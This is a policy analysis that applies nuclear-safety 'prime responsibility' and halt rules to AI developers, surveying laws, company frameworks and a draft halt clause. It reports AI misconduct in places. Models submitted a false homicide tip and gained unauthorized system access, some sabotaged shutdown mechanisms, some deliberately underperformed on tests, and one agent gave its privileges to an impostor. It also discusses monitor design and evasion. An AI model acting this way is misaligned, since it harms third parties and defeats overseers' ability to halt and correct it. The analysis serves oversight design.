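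These are good arguments about who should prevent harm and who should pay for it, but they are weaker about who should halt a system. A court can take two years to decide that a developer was 60 percent to blame for a loss and a bank 40 percent, but halting an agent can't be divided that way. If the duty to halt it depends on who knew more and who had more control, the companies may still be arguing about that after the agent has emptied an account.

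*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, mentions a suggestion that people can use uncertainty about who is responsible to avoid responsibility. It also discusses the more generous view that such gaps in responsibility are welcome because they spare individuals from unfair blame. The paper rejects leaving the gaps alone and aims to clarify them and reduce them where possible.

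Reed and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because they keep one company primarily responsible. Their proposal is close to Principle 1, which also gives one party the prime responsibility and others lesser duties. But they doubt whether the company that uses the AI can know enough to carry out its part.

### Copies that nobody controls

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can only ask people to delete them. Suppose that a month after release it discovers that the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and it makes that request to everyone who downloaded the weights. Even if each of 1,000 people independently had a 99.9 percent chance of complying, some copies would probably survive:

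chance that every copy is gone = 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37 percent

With 10,000 people, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. These invented figures are also too optimistic, because the people who want the dangerous ability are the least likely to delete it.

The developer therefore lacks the "commensurate authority" that INSAG wanted an operator to have, and could not carry out a duty to halt every copy. It does control the release, which is its last chance to keep strangers from getting a dangerous model. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has to show that an AI system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way". This is hard to show for an open-weight model, because strangers can run it however they like.

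Open weights have an advantage here too, because a hospital that runs its own copy of a model does not have to worry that a distant company will cut off its access.

After the release, each person who runs a copy is responsible for what that copy does. This works reasonably well for a bank with a known address, but badly for an anonymous criminal. Hosting companies can still close the accounts of customers who run dangerous copies. That would help with a very large model, which needs many chips, but not with one that fits on a laptop.

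People can also change an open-weight model. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that in the EU, a company becomes the legal provider of an AI system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, and the original provider has to cooperate. The nuclear pattern has no real equivalent, because a licensee that modifies its reactor still leaves one reactor and one licensee. The original open-weight model remains in use alongside the modified version, and a different party may be responsible for each.

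A stranger might remove the safeguards that stop a copy of a model from giving advice about weapons. The stranger would then have created the immediate danger and be the only person who could halt that copy. But the developer gave the model its knowledge of weapons and could have foreseen that somebody would remove the safeguards. It seems fair to hold the stranger responsible for the altered copy and the developer responsible for releasing a model that was so easy to alter.

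The closest nuclear parallel to a copy of an AI system with no responsible owner is an "orphan" radiation source, which paragraph 3.9 of the IAEA's principles leaves to governments. Stolen weights would fit this category well. Published weights fit less well, because the developer released them deliberately and most of their users may be doing nothing wrong. Still, if a copy is causing harm and nobody can trace its owner, only the state is left to deal with it.

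The state would find it much harder to recover every copy of a model than to recover a radioactive source. Inspectors may be able to find a source with a radiation detector, and locking it away controls the danger. A copy of a model gives off nothing and never decays, and finding one copy does not show how many others exist. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues compared AI chips with uranium and similarly found that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware.

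For risks outside normal regulatory control, the IAEA also considers protective action justified only if the benefits outweigh the costs and any new risks. Searching every private computer for one model's weights would probably fail this test. Repairing the software the model can attack might well pass, although this would protect people without halting the model.

### What scholars have made of nuclear comparisons

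Of the works Hatz reviews, those on domestic safety regulation come closest to the question of who should be responsible for an AI system. Hatz describes this literature as relatively new and quite optimistic about adapting proven rules to AI.

Several of these authors would give developers more to do. Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that they are keeping certain risks below preset limits, an approach that Hatz calls a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report as incidents. Others want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. According to Hatz, though, none of these authors gives developers a prime responsibility they cannot delegate, or settles who should act first when a host or deployer could also stop the system.

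Hatz also discusses Cha (2024), who sees the IAEA as a possible model for parts of AI governance, such as setting standards and promoting safe use. Cha recognizes two obstacles. Software is harder to monitor and control than nuclear material, and private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. The second matters little here, because private companies already hold licences for nuclear plants. The first is more serious, because a regulator knows where every reactor in its country is but cannot know where every copy of a model is.

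Afina and Lewis (2023) object to the nuclear comparison more generally. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, they argue that treating AI as an existential threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. The operator's responsibility does not depend on AI being such a threat, since a company can be responsible for a machine that could never threaten humanity.

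RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against expecting too much from simple analogies. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and the familiar story that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is too simple. It is sensible to be similarly cautious about applying the operator's responsibility to AI, because INSAG could draw on existing good practice at nuclear plants and AI has no equally settled practice.

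*How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* comes fairly close to applying the principle to developers. It compares the licences that Sam Altman has proposed for powerful AI models with the licences of nuclear operators, whose conditions include a legal duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The comparison puts the developer in the operator's place, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a host or a deployer could also act.

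No author appears to have applied prime responsibility itself, including the ban on delegating it, to AI developers. The nuclear regulators come closest when they consider AI inside power plants, but there the responsible company is the plant's operator, which deploys the AI.

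## How far AI law and company policy already place the duty on developers

Governments and companies have adopted parts of the nuclear arrangement for AI without citing it. In November 2023, after a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that developers of the most capable AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. The wording of the Bletchley Declaration is comparative, like that of Principle 1. It gives developers more responsibility than others, but not sole responsibility. The declaration is not binding, and although it mentions safety testing and evaluations, it does not specify who should stop a system that fails them.

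Later laws are more specific. The table compares these laws, the bills before the US Congress, and the companies' policies with the five parts of the nuclear arrangement.

| Part | EU AI Act | California and New York | Pending US bills | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named holder | The provider, usually the developer | Large developers | Developers of advanced models | The company itself |
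| No delegation | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions | Silent |
| Authority and competence | Duties to test models and reduce risks | Duty to publish a safety framework and follow it | SAFE AI Act could require human oversight | Internal thresholds and review bodies |
| Duties for others | Deployers must suspend risky uses of high-risk systems | Almost none | Outside or government evaluators | None that bind others |
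| Regulator that can order a stop | Yes | No | Yes, in all three | No |

All four columns point to the developer. They differ most on whether anyone can stop a system against the developer's wishes.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The threshold for acting is fairly low, because the provider doesn't need the kind of proof that NRC staff thought they needed at Davis-Besse.

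Article 20 is narrower than a general duty to halt dangerous systems. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers particular uses, such as assessing loan applicants or choosing between job candidates, and probably not the bank's agent that paid invoices twice. The provider also has to correct or withdraw a system only if it breaks the rules. If a system follows the rules but turns out to be dangerous, the provider has to investigate and inform the authorities, which can then order the provider to act.

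Deployers have a separate duty. A bank that has reason to think its loan software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither the bank nor the provider has to decide who is at fault before stopping its part, because the bank deals with its own use of the software and the provider with the product. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can halt them "in a safe state". Nuclear engineers use the same term, but the Act leaves providers to work out what it means for loan software.

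These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them until December 2027.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's failed SB 1047. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify when these providers must stop.

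A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the companies must take measures that can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. But each company sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, whereas a nuclear licensee proposes its limits to a regulator that can reject them or add others.

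The European Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. This step seems sensible for a risk that takes months to develop but too slow for one that takes hours. NRC staff held a similar discussion with FirstEnergy, and it ended with the Davis-Besse reactor running for another 47 days.

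The Commission can fine a noncompliant provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary developer with sales of $30 billion a year, the maximum would be about $900 million. Withdrawing all its models for a week would cost it an estimated $2.4 billion, including the loss of customers who never came back. A developer that considered only these two figures would keep its models running and pay the fine, though it would probably then face further action.

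The Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that signs the code accepts some duties during that period, but one that hasn't signed may have none under the Act until it releases something. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected dangerous properties to arise mainly during training, when the Act applies least.

### California and New York

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement in 2024. Before training a powerful model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have needed the means to shut it down promptly and completely, and would have had to describe the conditions under which it would do so. The shutdown would have covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not open-weight copies held by others, which the developer could not halt.

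SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. Both the developer and the host would therefore have needed to be able to stop a system, but the bill did not settle which of them should act first.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. It highlighted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, all of which would make large developers publish their safety protocols. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as the focus of an emerging consensus on regulating the most advanced models, even though the federal government had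 opposed the states' efforts.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require a developer to halt anything, and it gives no state official the power to order a halt.

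New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. The resulting law is close to California's, but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and creates a new office to oversee developers.

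California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a written promise to pause has some legal force. The force is small, because $1 million is about 18 minutes of sales for the imaginary developer. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law may make vague frameworks more attractive than precise ones, because a developer that never promised to pause can't be fined for breaking that promise.

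How the two laws define an incident also affects whether regulators hear about near misses. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the state laws with a 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, while the federal draft's did not. But the state laws count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which the draft left out. A law that combined the state and federal definitions would give regulators more warning than either one does.

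### Three bills before Congress

The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft Act could override three state laws on frontier developers. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* reports that this provision drew heavy criticism. The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 23 July. This bill still took precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, and it also contained a power to suspend development or deployment.

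Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other bills have been introduced. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

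The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to seek and receive approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator didn't reply, the model would stay unreleased without anyone having to decide to stop it. This resembles the NRC's enforcement discretion, where the reactor stops if the regulator doesn't reply. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

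Approval before release does not help with a model that becomes dangerous after release, or with one that the developer never intends to release. It also carries the risk that INSAG's advisers saw when regulators take over safety decisions.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organizations to verify what developers tell the government. The government could block a dangerous model, which leaves the decisive step to the regulator. Without a federal standard, though, a developer would have no fixed limit of its own to watch, like control room staff who know that an inspector can shut the plant down but have no written temperature at which to do it themselves.

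The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, as well as "meaningful human oversight". According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

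Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would have to meet the standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give them a reason to halt a misbehaving model before anyone ordered them to. The regulator could also act on its own by issuing emergency halting orders. The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. For about a year and a half, the government could therefore order a halt but would lack most of the means to find out when one was needed.

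Embedded evaluators would make the government less dependent on the developer's account than the NRC was on FirstEnergy's. But the NRC's resident inspectors did not understand the warning signs at Davis-Besse, so the evaluators would also need to be experts.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills rely on approvals, government orders and liability to get running systems halted when the developer has doubts. None of them plainly requires the developer to halt a system in that case.

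### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the version of each.

| Framework | When the company would hold back | Who decides | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, February 2026) | It would delay development if it believed it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe | Its leaders | Anthropic |
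| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | It would halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025 versions) | It would hold back general release of a model that reached a critical capability level until an internal body accepted the case for its safety | Internal review bodies | Google |

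OpenAI's promise is the closest to a nuclear operating limit because it names a capability level and an action. That level is much harder to recognize than a water temperature. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches it if it could find and use previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. People who wanted to continue could argue for a long time about whether a model had reached that level.

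The person who makes the final decision at OpenAI is also most responsible for its commercial success. The board can overrule him, but only if it learns of the problem in time. None of these frameworks gives a junior employee the authority over a model that a shift supervisor has over a reactor.

A company can easily change such a promise on its own, as Anthropic has done. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with a conditional promise to delay and regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's reason was that less careful competitors would press ahead. But the new promise applies only while the company believes it is winning, so it will not bind Anthropic in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

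OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt them. Each of the three therefore makes its caution depend partly on what its rivals do, whereas a nuclear licensee must stay within its temperature limit even if another plant exceeds its own.

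Outside checks on these promises are increasing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told developers of frontier models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor could determine whether a company had followed its framework, but could not stop the company from rewriting it.

### Anthropic cuts its evaluations off from the internet

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a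 tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

The case that attracted the most attention involved a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a tip form. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name.

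The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The delay was more troubling than the harm:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, by their account | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report and announces the halt | 83 |

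CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also dates the notification to 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Their statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

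Anthropic had also been slow to find more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four times that Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that its search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

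METR's involvement helped before METR had read anything, because preparing material for an outsider made Anthropic recheck its own records. The same outside evaluation partner had built all four tests. Under the nuclear rule, the partner's mistakes would not reduce Anthropic's responsibility.

The October suspension is a real halt by a developer, and no regulator appears to have ordered it. Anthropic acted while it was unsure how well it could detect such behaviour, which is close to conservative decision-making. It also suspended more than the tests in which it had found problems. However, customers could still use the models, and Anthropic could still run evaluations offline, so the company lost some realism in its tests but presumably little revenue. The suspension is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic would withdraw a profitable model.

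Existing law would probably not have required even this much. The false tip caused no death or injury, so it does not seem to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. California law requires Anthropic to have a published framework and follow it, but this does not oblige the company to notice a form that a model filled in.

Anthropic has also built something like an automatic trip. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be on the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that newer tools blocked every case in the October report when Anthropic tried them. This is weaker evidence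 that they would block new cases, since the engineers already knew what the tools had to catch.

Anthropic plans to restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut-off will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic set this condition and will itself decide when it has been met. A nuclear licensee also makes its own check before an ordinary restart, but it follows procedures it wrote before the reactor tripped. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI now at the AI oversight lab Transluce, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily. But he told TechCrunch that they underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

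## A duty to halt AI systems written on the nuclear pattern

Anthropic set its own terms for cutting its evaluations off from the internet and reconnecting them. A law could instead require AI developers to make such decisions within limits that a regulator has approved. Nuclear rules already contain much of the wording such a law would need.

Existing AI law contains little of a nuclear-style duty to halt AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws, standards and company policies and finds only seven with a binding requirement to stop something. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system that is already running. None sets the order in which the people involved should carry out a halt, or the conditions for restarting.

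The clause in this table is an invented draft, not a bill before any legislature. It would apply to developers of the most capable models for as long as they control access to those models.

| Part | Draft wording | Borrowed from | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Holder | The developer is responsible for halting its model. It may hire others to do the work but may not transfer the responsibility. | The IAEA's Principle 1 | The developer in the licensee's place |
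| 2. Limits | The developer proposes limits for training and using the model, with reasons. It may start neither until the regulator approves them. | Section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations | What the limits measure |
| 3. Actions and times | Each limit states what staff or equipment must do after a breach, and how soon. The system must end in a safe state. | Section 50.36 and the shutdown clock | The definition of a safe state |
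| 4. Doubt | Staff who cannot tell whether the system is within its limits bring it to a safe state without delay. | The IAEA's guide to operating limits | Its use for AI |
| 5. Duty staff | A qualified person is on duty whenever the system runs, and may halt it without permission or fear of punishment. | The IAEA's guide to plant operations | Its use for AI |
| 6. Notice | Within an hour of a halt or a known breach, the developer tells the regulator, the host and anyone who may need to act. | Nuclear reporting rules | The hour and the list of recipients |
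| 7. Restart | The developer finds the cause, and an independent reviewer checks the repair. After a breach of a safety limit, the regulator must also agree. | Section 50.36 and the IAEA | A deadline for the regulator's answer |
| 8. Host | The host keeps and tests the means to stop the system on its machines. It uses them when the developer or regulator orders it to, or when the developer does not answer a warning within 30 minutes. | California's failed SB 1047 | The host's power to act alone after 30 minutes |

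### A safe state for an AI system

The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state", and the term is harder to define for an AI system than for a reactor because the parts of an AI system can run separately. The model only produces text and commands. A separate program carries out the commands, using passwords and digital keys for mailboxes, payment systems and other tools. The program can still carry out commands it has already received after the model is stopped, and the model remains available to its other users if only the program is stopped. As Perez points out, even cutting the power does not undo earlier effects, and it may destroy the logs that investigators need.

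An AI system could count as being in a safe state when:

- neither the model nor any program acting for it is taking new actions, apart from an approved fallback service;
- staff have finished, cancelled or taken over every task it left incomplete;
- people who cannot do without the service are getting enough of it from another source;
- staff have saved the records and can keep the system from restarting.

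This definition is new, but its third condition draws on Perez's proposal that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops. A hospital, for instance, would still have to be able to decide which patients to treat first, but it would not have to maintain its full previous service.

The work that remains after an AI system is halted resembles cooling a reactor after a trip, except that the problems left by the halt can grow, while decay heat falls along a known curve.

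| What remains after the stop | How it changes | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor's decay heat | Falls predictably from the moment of shutdown | Cooling |
| An agent's unfinished tasks | Cause harm when they fall due, perhaps days later | A list of pending tasks and someone able to cancel them |
| Hospitals and firms that relied on the system | Their backlog grows every hour | An older model, or staff who can do the work by hand |
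| Copies on other machines | Keep running until somebody stops them | A halt at every host; copies outside the developer's control are beyond its reach |

A developer can prepare for this. Perez suggests a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it. If an agent orders 40 payments an hour and the bank holds each for two hours, staff can still cancel about 80 payments after a halt. Without the delay, they would have to ask the recipients for the money back. The delay would be unacceptable for some tasks, such as ordering blood for an operation, so the limits would have to exempt them.

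### A single holder as a single point of failure

If one developer has to act first, the public depends on that developer being alert, honest and in control of its own systems. An intruder who took over the developer's controls could disable both the halt mechanism and the model's ordinary safeguards at once.

The clause makes the developer responsible for halting the system without taking the power to halt away from anyone else. A deployer can still switch off its own product, and the host must act if the developer doesn't answer. The objection is therefore not a good reason to reject the clause, as it would be if only the developer could halt the system.

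A harder problem arises when three different companies control an agent's model, program and machines. Perez proposes a plan, agreed before the system goes into use, that binds every company whose cooperation a halt requires. The developer could write that plan as part of its limits and remain responsible for checking that everyone had carried it out. Voluntary cooperation is weaker. When companies worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which appeared in 2008, a participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

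The ban on transferring responsibility also closes a gap in EU law, which can pass the provider's role to a company that rebrands or modifies a high-risk system. The original provider may still run the model, so the duty can move to a company less able to carry it out.

### Limits without a water temperature

AI has no agreed quantity like the temperature of a reactor's cooling water. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three candidates. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A model's capabilities are a better guide but harder to measure. The third candidate is the risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. This is what people care about, but estimates of it are highly unreliable.

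Other industries set limits on risk. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies choose similar figures, use them to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

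Progress since then has been modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer scored its risks numerically but never stated which score was too high, and found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators on the question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still reports a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technological change.

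A halt duty does not have to wait for that consensus, because many nuclear limits do not measure danger directly either. When a spray pump fails its test, the plant has to act even though nothing is overheating. AI developers can likewise set limits on their safeguards. These examples are invented:

| Limit | Kind | Required action after a breach | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses only accounts that its customer has registered | Safety limit | Revoke its passwords and halt it | Seconds, automatically |
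| The monitor catches at least 99 percent of planted violations | Operating condition | Repair the monitor or disconnect the agent's tools | 4 hours |
| A stop command works at every host | Operating condition | Repair the link or stop using that host | 24 hours |
| The model stays below a set score on tests of finding unknown software flaws | Safety limit | Withdraw general access until stronger safeguards pass review | 24 hours |

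The figure of 99 percent could come from a short calculation. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day, and the model tries to exceed its permissions in 1 task out of 100,000. That makes 10 attempts a day. If the developer and the regulator agree that no more than one attempt a week should get past the monitor, the monitor has to catch at least:

1 − (1/7 ÷ 10) ≈ 98.6 percent of attempts

A limit of 99 percent leaves a small margin. Engineers can test whether the monitor meets it by planting 300 fake violations. If the monitor caught only 99 percent of violations, it would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 300 (0.99^300), so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that it meets the limit.

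The evidence is reliable only to the extent that planted violations resemble real ones. Unlike a thermometer, an AI model can also distort its own measurement. Perez cites research in which models deliberately did badly on capability tests, and a model that did so could score below the last limit in the table while being able to exceed it. The limits on permissions, monitors and stop commands are more trustworthy because they are checked by testing equipment outside the model.

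### Whether a regulator could approve the limits

A regulator that understands less than the developer may approve whatever it receives. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept that regulators have limited expertise and information, but assume that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The paper recommends starting mainly with broad principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, urgently building the regulator's expertise, and probably moving towards more specific rules over time.

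The draft clause follows this advice in the statute but not within the company. Legislators would write only the general duty, and each developer would propose its own figures. Those figures have to be specific from the first day, because an engineer on duty cannot act on a principle that AI systems should be safe.

The developer would defend its figures in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into four parts: the conditions in which the system will run, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence. One sample objective is that the system's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. The developer also has to work out which precautions are adequate, as it would under the nuclear principle,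 whereas detailed government rules leave that job to the regulator.

Safety cases have their own weaknesses. Reviewing them depends on judgement, so a poor safety case can pass, and a regulator may come to rely on the industry's knowledge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also concedes that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

Three specialists in safety engineering and law have since criticized how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that a safety case normally covers a system from early design to retirement, while the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release. It warns of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. The draft clause meets part of this criticism by requiring approved limits before training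 starts. The paper also objects to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. A halt limit must stay fixed while staff are using it, but the developer can apply to change it between incidents, as American nuclear licensees do.

Frequent changes would create a lot of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that AI systems change faster than people can rigorously document them, and that there are no common standards for updating the evidence. If a developer releases a new version every month and a review takes three months, the regulator will always be studying an obsolete model. The regulator could let the old limits carry over when the changes are small, but somebody would have to decide what counts as small.

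Approved limits can also make people stop thinking. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". A developer might similarly pass every planted test while its engineers ignored a pattern that no test covered. The rule for doubt is meant for such cases, but it works only if someone admits to the doubt.

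### The cost for smaller developers

Licensing tends to favour large companies. Suppose preparing safety cases and staffing a desk day and night costs $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of annual sales for a developer with sales of $30 billion, but 20 percent for one with sales of $100 million. The large developer might welcome the rule because it keeps competitors out.

Limiting the clause to the most capable models reduces this problem. Koessler and colleagues suggest using training computation as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A small company that builds a product on somebody else's model would not be the holder or need a safety case. The regulator could also publish standard limits for common kinds of system, as the NRC does for each main family of reactors, so a new developer could copy most of them.

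Established companies could still bear the cost more easily than a start-up that wanted to train its own leading model. But such a start-up would already have to pay for enormous amounts of computing, and a system that can break into other companies' servers is just as dangerous when its owner is small.

### Systems that act faster than people

An agent that acts every two seconds can take 300 actions while an engineer spends ten minutes deciding whether to stop it. The clause relies on an automatic trip for this kind of danger. Equipment that disables the agent's passwords within five seconds would limit it to two or three actions.

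Some research suggests that warning signs can appear early enough to halt an AI system before a violation. In a study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At two seconds a step, that gives about seven seconds' warning, which is enough time for a program to respond but not for a person.

The trip has to work without the model's cooperation. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this. Moving the instruction to the developer's standing instructions, which rank above the user's, made most models more likely to resist. These were contrived tests of models from 2025. In a more realistic set of harmless scenarios, the rate was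 about 16 percent, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour in the study. Still, a developer that can revoke the program's passwords shouldn't rely on asking the model to stop.

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying anyone. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A stop command therefore needs a digital signature that equipment outside the agent can check. Otherwise a criminal could use the command to attack a hospital, for instance.

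Automatic trips will also stop some systems that were working properly. AI developers know less about their systems' normal operation than reactor designers know about a reactor's, so they should expect more false trips at first. The fallback service has to be good enough to make those trips tolerable.

### Doubt, and the person on duty

Nobody fully understands how a large AI model works, so if engineers had to halt any system they did not fully understand, they would have to halt all large models permanently.

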